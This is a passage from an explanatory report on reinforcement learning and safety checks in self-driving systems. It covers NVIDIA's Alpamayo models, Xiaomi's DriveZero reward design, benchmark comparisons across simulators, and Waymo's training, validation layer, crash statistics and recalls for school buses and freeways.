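The paper also reports tests in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator, which redraws the camera images as the car moves. These tests measure the benefit of learning to explain, not of the reward. In 75 difficult scenes, the model that gave reasons left the road in 11 per cent and a model without reasons in 17 per cent. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent, which the abstract reports as a 25 per cent reduction. This is a difference of about one scene, well within the paper's margins of error. The average distance between close encounters or road departures rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres, but it hardly changed, at 0.86 and 0.87 kilometres,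 when only encounters that were the car's own fault were counted.

AlpaSim's images get worse as the car leaves the recorded route, so NVIDIA ignored any event more than four metres from the route. This is sensible in a test, but if a training reward used the same rule, a car heading for a close encounter could escape the penalty by first swerving more than four metres off the route.

### Newer Alpamayo models and the checks around them

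Alpamayo 1, the first model NVIDIA released, was trained without reinforcement learning. NVIDIA added it in version 1.5, according to *ReasonBreak* (2026), and has since moved training into closed loop. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes AlpaGym, which trains the model as it drives in AlpaSim. The reward in NVIDIA's instructions for AlpaGym comes from AlpaSim's own measures, so a good AlpaSim result after this training partly reflects how well the model learned to score on those measures.

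Alpamayo 2 Super, announced in May 2026, has a 32-billion-parameter model for understanding the scene and a 2.3-billion-parameter model for planning the path. DataNorth's *NVIDIA releases Alpamayo 2 Super for autonomous driving* reported that it scored 79.2 on LingoQA, a benchmark of questions about driving scenes, and ranked first among nearly 40 models. The model behind *Alpamayo-R1* had scored 66.2, so the family has become much better at describing traffic, but LingoQA doesn't measure how safely a model drives. NVIDIA also offers the large model as a teacher for other driving models and as a critic that evaluates them.

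The newest member, Alpamayo 2 Edge, is designed to run in the car itself. NVIDIA introduced it on 10 November in *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). A Chinese news report, 雷峰网's *英伟达博客发声*, put the improvement in its closed-loop performance at 48.9 per cent. The effect on safety depends on the starting point. An improvement of that size on the earlier half-kilometre between events would give about 740 metres.

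Halos is NVIDIA's name for the safety system around models like these. According to NVIDIA (2026), it covers the computers that train the model, the simulation that tests it and the computer in the car. In the driver-assistance system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA runs an end-to-end network beside a conventional safety stack built on Halos. The safety stack checks the network at runtime and can apply explicit rules that the network lacks. The protection it gives depends on when it may overrule the network and what the car does next. The RSS check in *AutoAgent0* fell short on both points.

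### DriveZero: a camera planner with a machine for a teacher

Closed-loop training on camera images is slow because a simulator has to draw every frame. *DriveZero*, from the carmaker Xiaomi, avoids this by having a small teacher policy learn to drive by trial and error from exact positions instead of images. A larger student learns to copy the teacher using only camera images.

The teacher practised in almost 200,000 simulated worlds at once for about 21 hours. Its reward at each step is

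r = h + (1 − d)·( g + q₁·q₂·q₃·q₄·q₅·q₆/110 )

A collision sets h to −1. Leaving the road subtracts a base of 2 points, adjusted for speed. Either event sets d to 1 and ends the drive. Reaching the destination adds a single bonus, g, of 0.5. The six q values, each from 0 to 1, measure lane crossing, distance from the lane centre, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. The reward multiplies these values, so a step with a time-to-collision value of 0.2 and five perfect values receives a fifth of the maximum, rather than the 87 per cent it would receive if they were averaged.

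A full drive has 110 steps and lasts 22 seconds. Before discounting, a perfect drive earns 1.5 points, and one that ends in a crash halfway earns at most 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. None of the six values measures progress, so a car parked safely in its lane could earn about 1 point. DriveZero's reward therefore ranks parking above crashing, unlike seven of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues checked. It still tolerates a lot of risk, because driving earns more on average than parking until a quarter of these drives end in a crash. Leaving the road also carries a larger penalty than a collision, so a policy that can only hit a pedestrian or swerve on to the verge might score higher by hitting the pedestrian.

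The Xiaomi team trained the student on recorded scenes with both images and positions. The teacher drove on from each scene for four seconds while other road users moved as they had in the recording. The student proposed 64 paths from the images, and training moved only the closest one towards the teacher's path. A separate part of the network learned to predict the components of each path's NAVSIM score. On the road, the student follows the path with the highest predicted score.

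The teacher can also show how it would drive to a different destination from the same starting point, which a recording can't. The team used a smaller version of the student to test what this added.

| What the student copied | Collision component (NC) | Progress | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 98.8 | 92.0 | 93.9 |
| The teacher | 98.6 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| The teacher, with extra destinations | 99.2 | 91.8 | 94.4 |

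The student did slightly worse when it copied the teacher than when it copied people, until the extra destinations gave it more examples to learn from. The result is stronger evidence for the value of varied training examples than for the value of the teacher's own driving.

The full system scored 94.8 on NAVSIM, the same as the human drivers in the recordings, and 95.3 after training on additional simulated scenes. The team describes the second version as the first end-to-end model to outperform the human driver on this test. Its lead comes entirely from progress, where it scored 92.5 and the humans 87.5. It scored lower than the humans on collisions (99.2 against 100) and time to collision (97.3 against 100). The humans' perfect marks overstate how safely they drive, because recordings of ordinary driving contain almost no crashes. Even so, a score that lets faster driving make up for extra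 collisions is a poor measure of whether a model is safer than a person. In some of the scenes where DriveZero did better, the human driver had waited although the road ahead looked clear.

Xiaomi has also used the method on real roads, in a small fleet. These cars run a staged system instead of the camera-only student. Separate software supplies a map and the positions of other road users, and the teacher uses them to drive.

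### Does a better score survive in another simulator?

DriveZero's student learned to predict the components of the NAVSIM score, so it should score highly on NAVSIM. Two other tests are more informative. NAVSIM's second version adds terms for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and a second stage in which the car starts out of position. HUGSIM is fully closed-loop, and the Xiaomi team ran its models there without further training. All three scores run up to 100 but measure different things, so they should only be compared within a column. A dash means the figure is not available.

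| Planner | NAVSIM, first version | NAVSIM, second version | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | – | 32.7 |
| DrivoR, with extra simulated scenes | 94.6 | 54.6 | 38.1 |
| DriveZero | 94.8 | 51.5 | 39.4 |
| DriveZero, with extra simulated scenes | 95.3 | 57.1 | 46.6 |

The extra scenes still improved scores on all three tests, by half a point on the first, where there was little room left to improve, and by 5.6 and 7.2 points on the others. Small differences on the first test were less reliable. DriveZero without the extra scenes beat DrivoR there by 0.2 points but lost to it by 3.1 on the second version. In HUGSIM's hard scenes, this version of DriveZero scored 16.0, below the much older UniAD's 20.6. The best planner scored higher than humans on NAVSIM but completed only 55 per cent of its HUGSIM routes on average.

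KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026) suggests that a model can do well in closed loop without being tuned on a safety score. It describes a camera-only model with 68 million parameters, trained in under a day purely by imitating human driving. In AlpaSim, the model outperformed two far larger ones, Alpamayo 1 and the reward-tuned Alpamayo 1.5. On six benchmarks, with the same weights throughout, it also roughly matched the best published policies that were likewise trained purely by imitation and not tuned for a particular benchmark.

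KE:SAI put much of its effort into keeping its network from relying on two shortcuts. A network that knows its own speed can predict most human driving by keeping that speed, but it then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. A network that knows points on its route can steer towards them even if a point is off the road. The group therefore withheld both inputs until the network had learned to use the images, much as Waymo hid the trail of past positions from ChauffeurNet. About seven of the network's 1,800 hours of training data came from AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have given it an advantage in AlpaSim. The models also differ in size, data and design, so the comparison can't show how reward tuning affected Alpamayo 1.5.

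That would require running the same network before and after tuning in a simulator that had no part in its reward. The comparison in *Alpamayo-R1* instead measures close encounters on the kind of recordings used for tuning, and the one in *DriveZero* uses the NAVSIM score that the student had learned to predict.

Testing a model in a second simulator can't reveal a fault that neither simulator checks for. *AXE* (2026) describes an entry to an AlpaSim driving competition that chooses among 8,192 stored paths based on collisions, road departures, progress and similarity to human driving. Its training labels leave out traffic lights, so it can drive through a red light.

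The reward for the Xiaomi team's teacher has no term for red lights, and neither does the nuPlan score on which the team tested it. In a separate experiment, the team added a red-light term to the reward. The share of scenes in which the policy ran a red light that the human driver had obeyed fell from 3.9 to 2.0 per cent, but the nuPlan score also fell in all six test settings, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points. Choosing between the two policies by nuPlan score would therefore favour the one that ran more red lights.

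## Waymo's robotaxi fleet: a trained driver, a critic and a separate check

Nearly all the results so far come from simulators, test tracks or short drives. Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the controls and had driven 271 million miles this way by the end of June 2026. The company trains its driving policy partly by reinforcement learning, corrects it with better examples after mistakes on the road, and runs a separate check on every plan.

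### One model for three jobs

Waymo outlined the system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* in December 2025. The system is built around a large network called the Waymo Foundation Model, which has three parts. The first combines camera, laser and radar readings over time. It produces a list of objects and also embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that encode information in a form the network has learned. The second is a slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, which interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane past it is clear, this part can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. The third part uses the output of the other two to predict what other road users will do, draw a detailed map and generate paths for the car.

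This design falls between a staged system and an end-to-end one. Training can adjust all the parts together, because the embeddings pass information between them without a hand-designed interface. But the network also outputs explicit objects and lanes, so an engineer can write a rule about the distance to a cyclist. Waymo uses these outputs to check the car's plans, to build simulated scenes and to score driving during training.

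Waymo adapts the foundation model into three large "teacher" models. The Driver plans paths, the Simulator generates traffic and sensor readings, and the Critic evaluates driving. All three are too big for everyday use, so Waymo trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce each teacher's output, a method called distillation. The student Driver runs in the car.

A student model may behave differently from its teacher in rare scenes, where it had few examples to copy. Five AI had a similar problem with PILOT, whose network copied an optimiser without enforcing the optimiser's constraints. Five AI also added a check after the network.

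### Learning in simulation and from the road

Waymo describes two training loops. In the inner loop, the Driver drives in the Simulator, receives rewards or penalties for its actions, and updates its policy to earn more reward. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), Waymo stresses that the simulated traffic reacts to the car, which BC-SAC's replayed traffic could not do.

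The outer loop starts with a mistake on a real street:

1. The Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records.
2. Waymo generates a better way of handling the same situation.
3. The Driver trains on this improved version.
4. The retrained Driver drives in the Simulator, and the Critic checks that the fault has gone.
5. Waymo decides whether to release the new software.

The second and third steps resemble DAgger, in which an expert supplies the right action for situations the learner reached through its own actions. The fleet's driverless miles now far exceed the miles Waymo's human drivers recorded, so the Driver increasingly learns from corrected versions of its own driving.

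In the last step, Waymo applies the twelve acceptance criteria it introduced in *Safe to Deploy*. These include whether the Driver meets its stated requirements and whether monitoring would catch new risks. A steering committee and a Safety Board oversee the decision. Their standard is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which leaves room for judgement about what is reasonable.

Waymo says that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". However, the Critic, the Driver and the Simulator all come from the same foundation model. If that model represents unusual roadworks poorly, the Simulator may never generate them, the Driver may drive into them, and the Critic may not flag the mistake. Mobileye's calculation for redundant sensors had the same weakness, since a second sensor adds little if it tends to fail when the first one does. Waymo also uses reports from riders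 and local communities, which don't depend on the model.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of AI in physical machines, raised a related concern in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*. "You have AI talking to AI," he said. "Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, objected more strongly to using simulated data both to build such models and to validate them. Waymo answered with its crash record, which then covered 127 million miles. That is a fair answer for the system as a whole, because real crashes don't depend on how realistic a simulator is, but it doesn't show that the Simulator accurately represents situations the fleet has not yet met.

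### The check on every path

Waymo rejects pure end-to-end systems because it is hard to understand how they reach decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads the company's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car can't undo the consequences. He said Waymo had found that pure end-to-end systems did not meet its safety standard at the scale of its fleet. The company has published no figures to support that finding. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with its head start.

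Waymo instead uses an onboard validation layer that checks every path the Driver proposes at runtime against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer a "hard backstop" against paths that break a limit or risk a collision.

The description leaves three points open. The layer is "AI-based" and uses techniques from reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear which of its limits are fixed formulas, as in RSS, and which are learned judgements that could be wrong. Waymo also doesn't explain what the car does after the layer rejects a path, and that response made a large difference in the *AutoAgent0* tests. Finally, the foundation model supplies signals for validating paths, but Waymo doesn't specify whether the layer relies on the same list of objects as the Driver. If it does, the layer can't protect a cyclist who is missing from that list.

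Waymo discloses even less about the training objective. It hasn't named any of the current reward's terms or weights, so outsiders don't know how large the penalty for a collision is, whether it grows with speed, or how much progress would offset it. They therefore can't run Knox and colleagues' comparison between a parked car and one that crashes halfway through its trip. Waymo also hasn't said how much of the Driver's behaviour comes from imitation and how much from reward.

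### How fast a careful driver reacts

British law and the UN's rules compare an automated car with a careful and competent human driver, but don't specify how quickly such a driver reacts. Waymo has built two computer models that specify this reaction time.

Waymo (2022) introduced the first, NIEON, which models a non-impaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. It estimates when such a driver would respond to a threat and what evasive action they would take. The response time depends on surprise. For example, a driver expects a car in a side road to wait. If it starts to pull out, evidence against that expectation builds up until the driver responds. The modeled driver therefore responds faster to a sudden movement than to an ambiguous one. Waymo can put this model into a simulated conflict and compare the result with the Driver's.

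In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) used reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, to compare the Waymo Driver with NIEON, a model of an attentive human driver. In 16 simulated conflicts that another road user had started, the Waymo Driver prevented 12 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent. NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84 per cent. The difference of two collisions could be chance, but NIEON is a demanding comparison because no real person is always attentive.

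A crash in January 2026 shows how much depends on the model's timing. Near a school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to NHTSA, other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and Waymo reported that the child's injuries were minor. The car had braked from 17 miles an hour to 6 before hitting her. Waymo used its earlier model of a human driver to argue that an attentive driver would have hit her at about 14, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026).

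If both drivers start at 17 miles an hour and brake at 8 metres per second squared, the one who hits the child at 6 needs to start braking only about a quarter of a second earlier. The comparison also treats the approach speed as given. If the human driver needs one second to respond, the child must have appeared a little less than 9 metres ahead, and the same driver approaching at 12 miles an hour would have stopped about a metre and a half short of her.

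The second model, ReD (Reference Driver), can represent that kind of caution. Waymo (2026) introduced it in June with the Delft University of Technology. ReD simulates how a driver's beliefs change as a situation develops, how the driver handles uncertainty about other people's intentions, and whether the driver then brakes, swerves or does both. The simulated driver can also anticipate a risk and avoid the conflict. Trend Hunter's *Human-Model Safety Systems* reported that the model includes a 0.2-second pause as the foot moves from accelerator to brake. At 17 miles an hour, a car travels a metre and a half in that time. ReD runs without human annotation, so Waymo could apply it to thousands of scenarios.

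Waymo presents both models as evaluation tools and doesn't mention using either as a reward. They may still influence training indirectly, since a poor result against ReD gives engineers a reason to retrain the Driver. Keeping them out of the reward makes the test more informative, because a Driver trained to beat ReD would probably do well against it, much as DriveZero's student did on the score it had learned to predict. Waymo still defines the careful driver it measures itself against, although it has released ReD's research code for academic use.

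### Crashes over 271 million miles

Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. These figures run through June 2026 and count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
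| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's counts come from the crash reports that NHTSA requires of every operator. The human benchmark comes from police reports and estimates of the miles people drive, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. An estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the company raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent.

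At these rates, Waymo's cars would have about 182 injury crashes, compared with 1,023 for human drivers over the same distance. Chance alone could easily move a count of 182 by 26 in either direction, which puts the reduction between about 79 and 85 per cent. For serious injuries the count is only three, against 58 for human drivers, which gives a range of roughly 85 to 99 per cent. Both ranges assume that crashes are independent, but Waymo's cars share their software, so a single fault could cause several crashes.

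The percentages also depend on the local human drivers. Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. They had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the exception, where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own figures show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there, but they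 cover a later period and leave out minor damage.

The human benchmark reflects average drivers, so beating it doesn't prove that a car meets the careful and competent standard. The benchmark also excludes freeways, and Waymo acknowledges that it can't adjust for the time of day. Waymo says the crash statistics are not meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough, which it determines through its release process and safety case.

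### Which part earned the result

A low crash rate is evidence about Waymo's whole operation, including three kinds of sensor, detailed maps, training by reward, the validation layer, remote assistants, and limits on where and in what weather the cars drive. The 271 million miles were also driven with many versions of the software.

ChauffeurNet compares the effects of different components by training five versions of a model and running them through the same scenes. No such comparison exists for Waymo's fleet, and removing the validation layer from cars on the road to measure its effect would endanger people. Waymo could instead publish how often the layer rejects a path and simulate what would have happened if the car had followed that path, but so far it hasn't done so.

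The reduction in injury crashes varies by type of crash. In collisions between vehicles at junctions, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 404, a reduction of 96 per cent. In rear-end collisions it had 88 where the benchmark predicts 169, a reduction of 48 per cent. This fits a car that watches every direction and obeys signals but can't stop other drivers from hitting it from behind. Better sensors, a well-chosen reward or a strict check could each produce this pattern.

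### A rule that overrode the school bus

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 vehicles.

The software had long included a feature to keep the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The feature did not cause this problem until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive off to make room.

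A prediction error triggered this behaviour, but the underlying specification was also faulty. The software gave "do not hold up a bus" priority over "stay stopped for children", so the car would also have driven off if it really had been in the way. The correction reversed that priority. Waymo didn't specify whether the old priority was a written rule, a weight in the reward or something the network had learned.

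The filing also shows how the outer loop handled the fault. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case, from 22 September, in which a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then drove past the bus. Engineers found the cause in October, and a safety committee approved a correction on 30 October. Every car had the correction by 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. In those eight weeks, the cars received all 12 of the citations that Waymo linked to the fault, but did not hit anyone.

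Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said it believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. But Austin's school district told NHTSA about five more cases that November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email sent to Waymo on 24 November, cites a letter from the district that listed 19 incidents. The district wanted the cars off the streets around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and NHTSA asked whether Waymo would comply.

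At least one later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus. A firm onboard rule could have kept the car stopped regardless of the answer, but it would also have kept the car stopped if the software had mistaken a parked bus for one with active signals.

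In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the correction had been adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The review is not a finding of fault. Waymo says it has received no citations for school bus violations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

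### Closed lanes on the freeway

The school-bus recall was the first of five between December 2025 and November 2026. A dash means that no cause is available.

| Recall | What the cars did | Cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | Gave priority to not holding up the bus | New software |
| May 2026 | Slowed for flooded roads but might not stop | – | At first, tighter weather limits and new maps |
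| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | Gave priority to avoiding other hazards, did not recognise the zone, or both | New software and better information on planned closures |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | – | None yet; the cars stay off freeways |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police directing traffic | An officer was briefly hidden from view in the crash that led to the recall | New software |

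The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April, when an empty car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps the same day, while it worked on a permanent remedy. These measures make the cars less likely to encounter flooded roads but don't change how the Driver responds to them.

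The construction-zone recall is closer to the school-bus case. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing the ramps to freeway roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the zone, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Failing to recognise the zone is a perception fault, while setting the wrong priority is a specification fault. The seven Bay Area incidents in one day show how a shared fault can affect many cars at once, unlike one human driver's mistake.

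Waymo took its cars off freeways after the May incidents. New software improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave the zones priority over other hazards, and slowed the cars when they detected a possible zone. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June.

The problem recurred, with eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. Another car, on Interstate 280, tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic and briefly drove on the shoulder.

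California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incursions had recurred despite corrective action, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year.

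Waymo filed the two latest recalls on 19 November, and each appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. In the recall over closed freeway lanes, the company reported no collisions or injuries and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The recall over police directing traffic followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer, then briefly lost sight of the officer because something blocked its view. Waymo had already finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November.

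The validation layer did not prevent these violations, although Waymo says it checks paths against traffic laws. It may have lacked the relevant rule, or it may have relied on the same incorrect reading of the scene as the Driver. If the car doesn't detect that a lane is closed, the Driver can propose a path along it and the validation layer can pass that path as lawful.

### Whether a good average excuses a bad habit

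Koopman and other safety specialists argue that a good average does not excuse specific unsafe behaviour. Police still fine a driver for passing a stopped school bus, even if the driver has a clean record and has avoided crashes elsewhere. An average can also hide a transfer of risk, such as a new technology that protects passengers but endangers schoolchildren. Waymo's figures show no such transfer for pedestrians in general, who were in 93 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts, but they don't include a separate figure for children near buses.

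The arithmetic supports the objection, since one more injury crash would lower Waymo's 82 per cent reduction by only about a tenth of a percentage point, even if the victim were a child getting off a bus. The school-bus and closed-lane violations that caused no crash don't affect the figure at all, so a company that judged its software by that figure alone would have had no reason to correct them.

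Waymo doesn't go that far. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported that when the company announced the school-bus recall, it cited a pedestrian injury rate twelve times lower than that of human drivers. Shepardson's *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (2025) quoted it as saying that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better". Waymo therefore accepts that it must correct a specific fault whatever its average safety record. The harder disagreement is over whether the cars should keep driving in the affected situations until a correction is shown to work.

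The average matters if the alternative is to take the whole fleet off the road. At the published rates, replacing a million of Waymo's miles with ordinary human driving would lead to about three more injury crashes. But regulators can choose narrower restrictions. Keeping the cars off freeways, or away from schools for an hour or two a day, would give up only a small part of the benefit. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, so the 82 per cent figure doesn't support letting the cars back on to them.
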